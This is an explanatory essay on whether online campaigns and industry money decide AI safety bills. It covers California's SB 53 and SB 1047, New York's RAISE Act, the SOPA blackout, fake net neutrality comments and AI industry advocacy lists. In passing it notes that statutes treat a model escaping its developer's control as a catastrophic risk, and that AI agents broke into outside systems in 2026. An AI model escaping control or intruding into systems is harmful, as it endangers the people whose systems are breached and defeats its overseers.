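# Can Online Mobilisation Make or Break AI Safety Laws?

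## AI safety bills and the ways the public can press on them

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that aims to prevent disasters by placing duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had such laws, the European Union covered the same models in its much broader AI Act, and the US Congress had proposals but no statute. While lawmakers were deciding on these measures, organised campaigns pressed them heavily through open letters, mass emails, paid influencers, protests by software developers and election spending. Observers disagree about how much this pressure mattered. Some think online campaigns got bills passed or defeated, while others think they had little effect on decisions that a few officials made for their own reasons. Judging between these views depends on knowing what the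 bills require and who can stop them.

### What the bills require

This section starts with California's SB 53 because New York later borrowed much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a database copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). That figure is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of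 its developer or user.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release a report summarising their risk assessments with each new model. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

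SB 53 is a disclosure law and does not directly forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. Its failed predecessor, SB 1047, went further. It would have let the Attorney General hold developers liable for harm and required them to be able to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the main step beyond California and New York. The audits begin in 2028, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification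 Organizations*. They also describe California's SB 813 of September 2026, which lets the state approve independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire one.

These kinds of duties fit poorly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The French company Mistral releases models this way. Developers cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it, so programmers who publish or build on such models have reason to read the liability clauses closely.

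Most state AI laws deal with subjects other than catastrophic risk. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* lists bias, discrimination and consumer deception as the usual ones, and another law firm, ZwillGen (2025), points to bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. A deepfake law protects an identifiable person from a forgery, a law on children and chatbots restricts what a product may do with a minor, and a data-centre bill covers water, electricity and who pays for them. In each case, somebody can usually point to harm they have already suffered. AI agents did break into outside systems in 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues think those breaches increased demand for independent checks, but the mass-casualty event that an AI safety law defines is still a forecast, so there are no victims to testify or affected residents to turn out at a hearing.

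### Where a bill can die

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone can stop a bill. American state legislatures have several, and California's are easy to trace. In the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, the first step is for an author, one of 40 senators or 80 Assembly members, to introduce the bill. Outsiders can get involved before then, and the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* advises people to suggest bill ideas and build relationships with lawmakers and their staff. Three advocacy groups (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) formally sponsored SB 53.

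The bill then goes to a policy committee, where it needs a majority of the members. Anyone can write in or testify. Letters matter mainly through a staff analysis, which typically lists supporters and opponents. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) sets a deadline of noon on the Monday before the hearing and states that staff need not forward letters to members' offices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists only organisations, so ten thousand form emails to a committee's address could leave a list like that unchanged.

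Bills that cost the state money must also go through a second committee, Appropriations, where outsiders have the least leverage. Bills costing more than $50,000 in the Senate or $150,000 in the Assembly go into the "suspense file". Lawmakers decide in secret what happens to them, and the chairs then read out the results quickly. CalMatters (2026) counted 90 of 332 bills killed in the Senate and 169 of 637 in the Assembly on one day in May 2026, including a proposal for a special electricity rate for data centres. The committee can also rewrite a bill without its author's consent, according to the California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update*. Analyses by the Senate Appropriations Committee do not list support and opposition. Pressure at this stage means reaching the chair or the leadership, and private calls are better suited to that than hashtag campaigns.

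Bills that survive go to the floor, where an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. The public can now press many legislators, each with voters at home. The California State Senate advises citizens to phone, write and visit, to get members of their group across the state to do the same, and to try newspapers and talk shows. The second house repeats the procedure, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. SB 53, for example, was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and passed the Assembly on 12 September, according to Plural's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Senate's first vote was 37 to 0. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records its vote to accept the final version, on 13 September, as 29 to 8.

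Once a bill passes both houses, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned, and has 12 days to act during the session or 30 at the end of the two-year cycle, according to the SLO Chamber's *California's State Legislature*. SB 1047 had the 30-day limit. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. This stage is attractive to a public campaign because there is one person to persuade and a known deadline, and anyone in the country can join in. It is just as attractive to a company whose executives can get a meeting with the governor.

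Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains that New York's governor can also sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second bill changing it, under an informal agreement. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she first proposed replacing the text with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some of their own provisions back in. A bill can therefore lose much of its content after the legislature has passed it.

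Preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject, can undo a state law even after it is signed. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models, the federal law would override SB 53, whose own text provides for this. SB 53 likewise overrides new city and county rules on frontier developers. A week before Hochul signed New York's bill, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order is weaker than an act of Congress, which is why the fight over state laws kept returning to Congress.

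In the EU, the European Commission drafts a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from national governments, each amend it and must then agree on one text, largely in closed negotiations. There is no governor to sign or veto the result, so pressure goes to members of the Parliament and national governments. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, and the Act came into force in August 2024. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes President Macron's open lobbying for exemptions that would help Mistral. It also reports that the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations was a compromise between camps that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

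### Who does the pressing

Political scientists distinguish inside lobbying from outside lobbying. Inside lobbying is direct, mostly private contact between an interest group and officials, usually about the content of a bill. For example, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote to SB 53's author to thank him for recent amendments and ask for a 60-day grace period to fix violations. Phone calls and meetings leave less of a record than letters do. Such letters are public records in California, but CalMatters (2026) found that even Capitol insiders struggle to get them, because someone has to request them bill by bill.

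Outside lobbying is an interest group's effort to influence officials by mobilising the public, such as when an advocacy group asks its mailing list to ring the governor's office. Astroturf is the fake version, a campaign that looks like spontaneous public support although a sponsor bought, prompted or faked most of the participation. A trade group would be astroturfing if it paid influencers to post its script as their own opinion, but not if it ran an advertisement under its own name.

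Four kinds of participant try to influence AI safety bills. Loosely connected individuals post, share and send emails without belonging to an organisation, which scholars call "connective" action. Open-source developers have technical knowledge and a direct stake in the rules for open-weight models; LAION, a German non-profit, lobbied on the EU AI Act as one of this group. Membership and advocacy groups, such as unions and parents' organisations, have staff and mailing lists, and continue from year to year. The fourth kind is campaigns that companies or wealthy donors pay for, whether for or against a bill.

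Real campaigns bring together different kinds of participants. The supporters of SB 53 included the AI company Anthropic, a council of iron workers, Mothers Against Media Addiction, several small AI safety organisations and the University of California. Industry is also divided. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously backed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Understanding an outcome therefore usually requires asking which participants reached the person who could block the bill and who paid for that access, not just whether "the public" or "the industry" won.

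### What "make or break" means

Pressure breaks a bill if the bill fails, or lawmakers gut it, when it would otherwise have passed, and makes a bill if the bill passes when it would otherwise have failed. Judging a campaign therefore requires working out what would have happened without it, which no one can observe because the legislature considers the bill only once, with the campaign going on around it.

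Campaigners can accurately describe the final RAISE Act as a loss or a gain, depending on which earlier version they compare it with, so they can pick the comparison that flatters their campaign. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the act lost its yearly audit and its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and that its maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. It looks gutted next to the bill that the legislature passed. But it is stronger than Hochul's opening offer, because legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, told reporters that the deal had moved New York "beyond SB 53".

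Loud campaigns are also easy to over-credit because they are visible, while a chair's private decision about the suspense file is not. Campaigners often join bills that already have a good chance or rally against ones already in trouble, so a campaign and an outcome can go together without one causing the other. Participants may also describe events in their own favour. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, presents the signature as a win despite millions in lobbying by big technology firms. That may be accurate, but a sponsor would describe any bill that passed as a win.

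The number of supporters is no better a guide to which side has more influence over a bill. The Assembly committee's register for SB 53 lists more than fifty names in support, three of them variants of "Encode", and nine as opponents or conditional opponents. Yet the same document lists many cuts that the bill's author accepted "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of independent audits and a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

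Official explanations give limited evidence of what influenced a decision. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentions no campaign and objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. Trade groups later described that as their own position on SB 1047. They may have persuaded him, he may have already agreed with them, or he may have needed a respectable reason and used theirs. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by computing power and adds a revenue test, so the objection is unlikely to have been decisive by itself. The lighter duties in SB 53 may have made it matter less.

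To argue convincingly that a campaign made or broke a bill, a researcher has to show that the person who could block it was leaning the other way beforehand, and that the campaign changed that. Such evidence is scarce. The bills' outcomes up to early December 2026 are easier to establish.

| Bill | Where | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | Provisional deal 9 December 2023; in force August 2024 | Chun and colleagues |
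| SB 1047 | California | Governor vetoed it, 29 September 2024 | Newsom |
| SB 53 | California | Became law 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Plural; Cooley |
| RAISE Act | New York | Governor signed it 19 December 2025 and the amended version 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; Cooley |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | US Congress | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Kalkar and colleagues |
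| SB 315 | Illinois | Governor signed it, 6 July 2026 | Levi and colleagues |
| FRONTIER AI Act | US Congress | Introduced July 2026; no enactment | Kalkar and colleagues |
| SB 813 | California | Enacted September 2026 | Kalkar and colleagues |

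## The case that online networks can decide a bill

The case for online networks begins as an answer to the economist Mancur Olson. His theory of group behaviour, set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), predicts that loosely connected individuals with no leader or membership list will be the participants least able to change a law.

### Olson's free-rider problem

Olson was interested in common goods, benefits that people receive whether or not they helped to produce them, such as the defeat of a bad bill. Suppose a programmer would be $1,000 better off if a bill failed, and one more email to the governor raises the chance of failure by one in a million. Her email is worth a tenth of a cent to her and takes ten minutes to write, so she is better off leaving it to other people. Everyone else in her position can reason the same way, so hardly anyone writes, even though they all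 want the bill to fail. People who take the benefit and leave the work to others are called free riders.

Small groups with a lot at stake suffer less from free-riding. A company that expects to lose $100 million has good reason to hire a lobbyist even if its rivals pay nothing. Olson argues that a large group needs a formal organisation that can discipline its members or reward them for taking part. So a handful of AI companies should beat fifty thousand unorganised developers nearly every time.

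### How networks get round it

The political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argued in 2012 that digital networks change how people act together. They called the result connective action, meaning large-scale action that people coordinate by sharing personalised messages online.

It starts with a personal action frame, a theme broad enough for each person to connect it to their own story. The standard example is "We are the 99%", from the 2011 Occupy protests against inequality. A nurse with student debt and a builder who had lost his house could both use it without agreeing on a programme. Traditional organisations spend much of their effort bargaining over a common position. In a review of Bennett and Segerberg's 2013 book, Cao (2016) says this priority of organisation over personal expression is what puts younger people off.

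Sharing is also rewarding in itself. Someone who posts about how a bill would hurt her gets replies, some recognition and the satisfaction of having said it. She would post for those reasons alone, so the tenth of a cent no longer matters.

The network then does work that once required an office and staff. Hashtags group the posts, links lead newcomers to a petition or a phone number, and reposting determines which messages spread. People can join at many points and do as much or as little as they like.

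The argument explains posts better than phone calls. Posting is public and sometimes fun, but calling a legislator's office is dull and nobody sees it. Olson's free-rider problem could therefore return with phone calls, which are what the lawmaker would notice.

Bennett and Segerberg do not claim that organisations have disappeared. They distinguish three types of network:

- In a **self-organising** network, individuals and their platforms do nearly everything, and formal organisations stay away or have little part. Occupy is the usual case. (The 2013 book calls this type "crowd-enabled".)
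- In an **organisationally enabled** network, organisations supply a broad theme and interactive tools, then let people take part in their own way.
- In an **organisationally brokered** network, organisations settle their differences, agree on a message and use the internet mainly to call out supporters. This is Olson's kind of collective action with better equipment.

As part of their evidence, Bennett and Segerberg compared two campaigns around the 2009 G20 summit in London. Put People First was organisationally enabled and invited people to bring their own concerns, while G20 Meltdown was organisationally brokered. Put People First drew more protesters and press attention, and other organisations linked to it and recognised it. Meltdown got little coverage, most of it hostile. Bennett and Segerberg concluded that looser networks are not necessarily weaker.

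The comparison covers only two campaigns, and they differed in more than structure. Cao points out that Meltdown was also more radical, which could explain both its smaller crowd and its bad press. More importantly for legislation, Cao questions how Bennett and Segerberg measure success, which is mainly by media coverage and shifts in public debate. Occupy did well on both but failed to take over the policy agenda. Their theory explains well why people turn up, but its defenders still need an example of a network stopping a bill.

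### The defeat of SOPA and PIPA

In September 2010 Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch introduced a bill to make it easier for the US Justice Department to shut down websites that trafficked in pirated films and music. Its successors, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives, would have cut accused foreign sites off from advertising, payment services and search engines. Members of both parties supported the bills, as did Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce.

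For the first year, the bills' main obstacle in Congress was one senator, Ron Wyden. He placed a hold, a Senate custom that lets a single member delay a bill, on the original version in November 2010 and on PIPA in May 2011. Without him, the original version might have passed before most of the people who later protested had heard of it.

The campaign grew quickly after SOPA was introduced on 26 October 2011. On 16 November, which organisers named American Censorship Day, websites "censored" their own pages and sent visitors to a form for contacting Congress. On 21 December the House Judiciary Committee published a list of companies that supported SOPA, hoping to show that the bill was good for business, but protesters used the list to choose targets. One user of the discussion site Reddit proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, a company that registers web addresses, and Go Daddy dropped its support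 for the bill the next day. Video-game players put similar pressure on the industry's trade association. On 14 January 2012 the White House, answering petitions on its own website, said that it did not support the legislation.

Four days later the English-language Wikipedia shut for 24 hours. Reddit and thousands of other sites also went dark, and Google put a link to a petition on its home page. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia blackout affirms overwhelming support for free and open Internet* (2012) reported that 162 million people saw the blackout page and more than 8 million American readers used it to look up their representatives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wikipedia* (2012), by 1.30 pm Pacific time 4.5 million people had signed Google's petition and at least 25,000 WordPress blogs had gone dark.

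Those numbers measure different amounts of effort. Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012) guessed that the 8 million look-ups had produced tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of calls. If so, at most about one look-up in ten led to a call, and possibly far fewer than one in a hundred. The calls still swamped congressional offices.

Lawmakers' public positions moved within a day. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* gives the tally for both houses together.

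| Declared position on SOPA or PIPA | Start of 18 January 2012 | Early 19 January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | Category not yet in use | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

At least six co-sponsors withdrew on the day of the blackout. Only two had withdrawn earlier, one of them the day before. ProPublica found nobody who came out in favour. ProPublica relied partly on readers' reports of what their representatives had said, and some lawmakers were hard to classify because they opposed the current text but promised to back a better one.

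This is unusually good evidence for this subject, because it records positions immediately before and after the blackout. But most of the new opponents had not previously declared a position, and the number of supporters fell by only 15. The blackout mainly moved uncommitted people, probably including many who had not thought about the bills at all.

It did not produce a Senate majority against PIPA either. Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members* reports that on the evening of 19 January, declared opponents led by 100 to 26 in the House but trailed by 22 to 37 in the Senate. According to a statement by a member of Congress in ProPublica's *SOPA Opera*, Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader and until then a strong supporter of PIPA, withdrew it from the floor anyway. House leaders shelved SOPA too. The protesters did not have to win a vote because they had made holding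 one unattractive to the leaders who controlled the schedule.

### Who led the campaign

In *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (2013), Benkler, Roberts and colleagues tried to find out where this campaign came from. They collected 9,757 online stories about the bills, published between September 2010 and the end of January 2012, and mapped the links between the sites that carried them. Writers link to pages they think are worth citing, so the number of incoming links is a rough measure of a site's prominence. They also drew separate maps for short periods, read the stories behind them and talked to some of the people involved.

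They found that the debate grew in three stages. For more than a year, it involved mainly a small group of technology news sites, non-profits and bloggers. Only 30 sites and organisations took part in September 2010. Techdirt, CNET and Wired raised the alarm, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tracked the bill and publicised a critical letter from 87 internet engineers. From mid-November 2011, larger participants joined, including Google, Mozilla and the communities of Reddit and Wikipedia. Millions of individuals joined only in the week of 18 January 2012, when about a third of all the stories appeared.

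Over the whole period, Techdirt received 337 incoming links, the Electronic Frontier Foundation 315 and Reddit 281, compared with 78 for the New York Times and 64 for Google. Small sites could also reach large audiences through bigger ones, along what Benkler and colleagues call an "attention backbone". For example, supporters of the bills had long repeated that piracy cost the United States $58 billion a year. When Julian Sanchez rebutted the figure on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, few sites linked directly to his post. But Techdirt wrote about it and Reddit users shared Techdirt's article, so the rebuttal reached many more people than the original post could have reached on its own.

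Many people in Washington instead credited Google or Wikipedia, and saw the protest as traditional lobbying by new corporations. The New York Times called it a "political coming of age" for the technology industry, in an article that Benton (2012) excerpted. Boing Boing's *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013) rejects this view and embraces the study, but Boing Boing had itself joined the blackout. Benkler also had a stake in the question, having defended an optimistic view of online politics for years.

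The timing supports the sceptics. After sixteen months of articles, letters and petitions, the bills had 80 declared supporters and 31 opponents. Then several of the most visited websites in the world presented the issue to people who had never read Techdirt, and at least 70 more lawmakers came out against the bills in a day. The link maps leave out email, Facebook, Twitter and private meetings, so they tend to pick out public campaigners and cannot rule out a larger role for the companies. Benkler and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and say they cannot clearly establish how much the early campaigners influenced the big sites.

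But the sceptics have trouble explaining why the sites acted. Wikipedia's contributors debated the blackout in public, with more than 2,000 taking part, and American Censorship Day had already given them a model. Corporate opposition had also not been enough without public pressure. Internet companies wrote jointly to the leaders of the relevant committees in November 2011, but two months later the bills still had more than twice as many declared supporters as opponents.

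The early network most likely supplied the arguments and helped to recruit the large sites, which then brought in the crowd. That makes the campaign against SOPA an organisationally enabled success, in Bennett and Segerberg's terms. It is much weaker evidence that a self-organising crowd can stop a bill by itself.

### Why the argument seems to fit AI

Benkler and colleagues warned that SOPA might be a special case because the subject fascinated people with technical skills, who needed only to block one specific proposal in a system with many veto points. That is a serious limitation for most policy areas, but AI safety bills meet both conditions.

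Software developers already have a network they can use to oppose such a bill. They share code on GitHub, exchange models on Hugging Face and argue on X. They follow one another for professional reasons, so a warning about a new law reaches them through people whose judgement they trust. Some of those people can explain what a liability clause might mean for a working programmer, as law professors and engineers did with SOPA.

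They also have a ready-made personal action frame. "This bill bans open source" fits in a post, and anyone can attach a story to it. A student can write about the model she adapted for her thesis, and a founder about the company he could not have started without free models. The slogan works whether or not it is accurate. A bill that makes developers answerable for harm, or requires them to be able to shut a model down, may discourage open release without banning it, depending on how courts read the clause, but a claim that qualified is not going to spread. Opponents of California's SB 1047 used a version of the slogan in 2024.

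The comparison with SOPA overstates the developers' ability to mobilise the public. SOPA threatened websites that ordinary people visited every day, and Wikipedia could show them the effect by blacking out its own pages. A law on frontier models does not visibly change how most people use AI. A state bill also reduces the number of people whose opposition matters, since a California senator has little reason to fear objections from programmers abroad. Developers have the kind of experts and specialist sites that opposed SOPA early, but it is less clear where they would find the millions of people who joined later.

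### Tufekci's objection

In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, the sociologist Tufekci (2017) accepts that digital tools gather crowds quickly but thinks the speed is part of the problem. She argues that people in power respond to what a protest signals about its organisers' capacities. She names three: narrative capacity, the ability to get attention and have people accept one's account of an issue; disruptive capacity, the ability to interrupt business as usual; and electoral or institutional capacity, the ability to threaten politicians' careers or change how institutions behave.

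A protest is convincing evidence of a movement's capacity if it would be hard to stage without that capacity. Tufekci borrows the idea of a costly signal from biology. Antlers take so much energy to grow that a weak deer cannot fake them, so rivals can judge a deer's strength by looking at them. The 1963 March on Washington was a costly signal that came at a peak of the civil rights movement, after years of boycotts and sit-ins. Occupy's encampment came at the beginning of its movement. Politicians therefore had much more reason to expect the march's organisers to be back at the next election, even though the two protests could look alike.

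Tufekci compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and lay ropes for inexperienced climbers on Everest. The climbers get high quickly but are in trouble when something goes wrong. Movements that skip the tedious work of organising miss the practice it gives them in making decisions together. When opponents change course or offer a compromise, nobody has the authority to respond, and the movement repeats its first tactic. Tufekci calls this "tactical freeze".

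She does not dismiss protest just because it is online. She notes that a Chinese dissident can risk more by tweeting than someone in the United States does by attending an antiwar march. The significance of an act depends on how much risk or effort it takes in its setting, and a form email in California takes almost none. A sponsor can also buy or prompt that kind of participation, which makes it even harder to interpret.

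Her argument casts doubt on SOPA as a guide to the present. Cybersalon's *New book explores how protesters and governments use internet tactics* summarises her view that early protests on social media succeeded partly because governments had not yet learned to interpret the signals. Congress had never seen anything like the online protest of 18 January 2012. Legislators considering AI bills have had more than a decade of mass emails and trending hashtags, and they may have learned to discount them.

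### Why blocking should be easier than building

Defenders of the network view can accept most of Tufekci's argument and reply that opponents of a bill rarely need the capacities she describes. Supporters have to agree on a text, find an author, decide which amendments to accept, survive several committees and, if they lose, come back the next year. Tactical freeze would defeat them. Opponents have to agree only that they are against the bill, and they may need to hold the crowd together for just the week or two in which a governor or a committee chair is deciding. If the crowd then breaks up, it hardly matters unless the bill returns.

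SOPA's opponents ranged from the left-leaning group Demand Progress to Tea Party conservatives, who would have struggled to write a copyright law together. Wyden and Representative Darrell Issa offered an alternative, the OPEN Act, which technology companies supported. Wikipedia held no blackout for it, and it never became law, even though the film and music industries had just been badly defeated. In February 2014 several of the same groups organised another day of online protest, partly to strengthen and pass a surveillance reform called the USA Freedom Act. More than 6,000 websites joined, compared with more than 115,000 in the SOPA protest by the organisers' count. Congress did not pass a version of the act until 2015.

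A blackout does not always stop a bill. The Russian-language Wikipedia went dark on 10 July 2012 to protest against a bill restricting the internet, and the lower house of parliament adopted it the next day. The tactic works only if someone with the power to block the bill worries about public anger.

If this view is right, online networks should be better at blocking AI safety laws than at passing them. Developers should do best against a bill that visibly threatens open-weight models and has reached one undecided official with a deadline. They should also find it easier to block part of a bill, by winning an exemption for themselves, than to write a replacement. Supporters of safety laws would need standing organisations to get anything passed. But the advantage can switch sides. When Congress considers overriding state AI laws, the people defending those laws would have the advantage,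 because they are the ones trying to block a bill.

Counting victories is a poor way to test whether online campaigns can decide a bill. Most legislatures kill many bills that face no online campaign, as California's Appropriations committees do through the suspense file. Campaigns to block bills would therefore succeed more often than campaigns to pass them, even if their posts and emails did nothing. Better evidence comes from bills that, like SOPA, had powerful backers and a clear path to passage before online opposition began.

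## The case that organised money decides and pays for the crowd

A company with a lot at stake can get round Olson's free-rider problem by paying to make it easy for other people to take part. It can use an advertisement to reach the programmer who had no reason to email the governor, and write the email for her so that she only has to press a button. If the company expects to lose $100 million and 500,000 people press the button at a cost to it of a dollar each, it spends $500,000, or half of one per cent of the expected loss.

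If campaigns generally work this way, visible public pressure depends mostly on how much campaigners spend. A large and apparently angry crowd would form when a bill threatens a rich industry but not when it threatens nobody with money, whatever people privately think. A legislator who gives way to the crowd would be giving way to whoever paid for it. To show this, a researcher needs evidence that money can produce a crowd and that the crowd changes what happens to bills. Evidence for the first is much easier to find.

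### Grassroots for hire

*Grassroots for Hire* (2014), by the sociologist Edward Walker, uses interviews, surveys and public records to study consulting firms that mobilise citizens for paying clients. Nearly 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, appeared on the client list of at least one of these firms. Walker's newspaper article *Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (2012) estimated that the business was worth $1 billion a year. Companies hire these firms most often when they face protest or controversy, and heavily regulated industries seem to be among the best customers.

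The consultants specialise in finding people whom nobody would expect to support the client. Legislators discount objections from a company's managers and shareholders because they know why those people oppose a bill. *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing* (Walker, 2014) gives the example of Intuit, which sells tax software and would lose customers if the US government filled in people's tax returns for them. Consultants recruited civil rights officials and religious leaders to argue that the change would hurt disadvantaged people.

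Walker compares such alliances to the "bootleggers and Baptists" who both supported laws closing bars on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the closures were good for business. Companies without principled allies often have to manufacture them. An AI company fighting a safety bill would want students, small start-ups and open-source programmers to speak for it, and many of them might agree with it anyway.

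A sponsor can build a crowd in three ways. It can subsidise people who already agree, for example by paying for a website, a coach to the capital or an advocacy group's staff. It can sign up people who barely understand what they are joining. Or it can invent supporters, by making up names or using real names without permission. Inventing supporters is always astroturfing, while the other two practices count as astroturfing only if the sponsor hides its role.

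An official who receives the letters may be unable to tell which practice produced them. The term "astroturf" supposedly comes from Senator Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 received many letters against his plan to raise alcohol taxes and dismissed them as "generated mail". *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) points out that the story does not make clear whether the alcohol lobby wrote and posted the letters itself or gave them to real citizens to sign.

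### The net neutrality comments

The best-documented case of inventing people comes from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them or selling faster access to them. The FCC received more than 22 million public comments, and New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

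Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, at about 49 cents each, and half a million fake letters to Congress. The group's members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, but James's report did not name the companies that paid for the campaign, according to Common Dreams (2021).

The campaign was supposed to sign up real people. It hired lead generators, firms that collect contact details by offering gift cards and sweepstakes entries, to find consumers who would put their names to a comment. Nearly all the firms made up the responses. They copied names and addresses they already held, and one used details that hackers had stolen and posted online. James found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and concealed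 the industry's involvement. A sponsor can therefore pay for real participation and get made-up responses, especially if it wants volume and does not check them.

Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. The total is more than the whole campaign cost, but the broadband companies paid none of it because James concluded that they had not broken New York law. Legislators had been receiving messages from invented supporters for years before chatbots could have written them. Lead generators from the net neutrality campaign also worked on other campaigns, which produced more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials (Insurance Journal, 2023).

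The case is weaker evidence that money buys crowds than it first appears. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of the fake comments, all supporting net neutrality, and an unknown source submitted another 1.6 million on the same side. More than half of the fakes therefore opposed the position that the broadband industry had spent $4.2 million promoting. Because one person with a computer can invent millions of commenters, the size of the crowd no longer tracks spending either.

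The industry's comments also probably did not change the result. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An official who needs cover has usually already decided what to do. The comments may have made the decision easier to defend, but they are poor evidence that money turned a likely defeat into a win.

### The crypto industry's template

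Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* describes how the cryptocurrency industry used a citizens' list and a large election fund together. The fund, Fairshake, was a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake and its affiliated committees made crypto the biggest industry spender in the 2024 US general election. The crypto exchange Coinbase was one of Fairshake's largest donors.

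Coinbase also created Stand With Crypto, a non-profit that gave candidates letter grades for their positions on crypto. It set up local chapters whose members wrote to and phoned Congress, and its supporters visited the Capitol at least four times. Stand With Crypto and Fairshake had no formal connection but often pursued the same aims.

The super PAC and the supporter list each made up for a weakness in the other. A super PAC can threaten a politician's career, but voting the way it wants looks like giving in to a few rich executives. A list of ordinary supporters gives the politician a more respectable reason to vote that way. Transformer found that few of the "advocates" became effective organisers, but they helped shift the conversation from what executives wanted to the "crypto voter". Journalists who doubted that there were many such voters had to mention Stand With Crypto's figures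 to the contrary.

Some of the industry's figures deserved more suspicion. The industry said it had mobilised 52 million people in 2023, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*. That would be about one in five American adults.

Chris Lehane, the political strategist who often gets credit for the crypto strategy, is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

### Build American AI's list

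The AI industry has a similar pair. Leading the Future is a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, campaigns for federal rather than state regulation and does not have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the non-profit's launch that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months.

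By February 2026, Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" and wanted a million by the end of May. It told Axios it had built the list through online petitions and digital outreach. Transformer found in Google's and Meta's public data that, by early March, its sign-up advertisements had received 10 million to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000.

If the advertisements brought in all 500,000 people, each name cost between $1.00 and $1.20. If some arrived another way, the cost per recruit was higher. The broadband campaign paid 49 cents for each fake comment, a little less than half as much. At these prices, a rich sponsor can afford to recruit real people and doesn't need to invent them.

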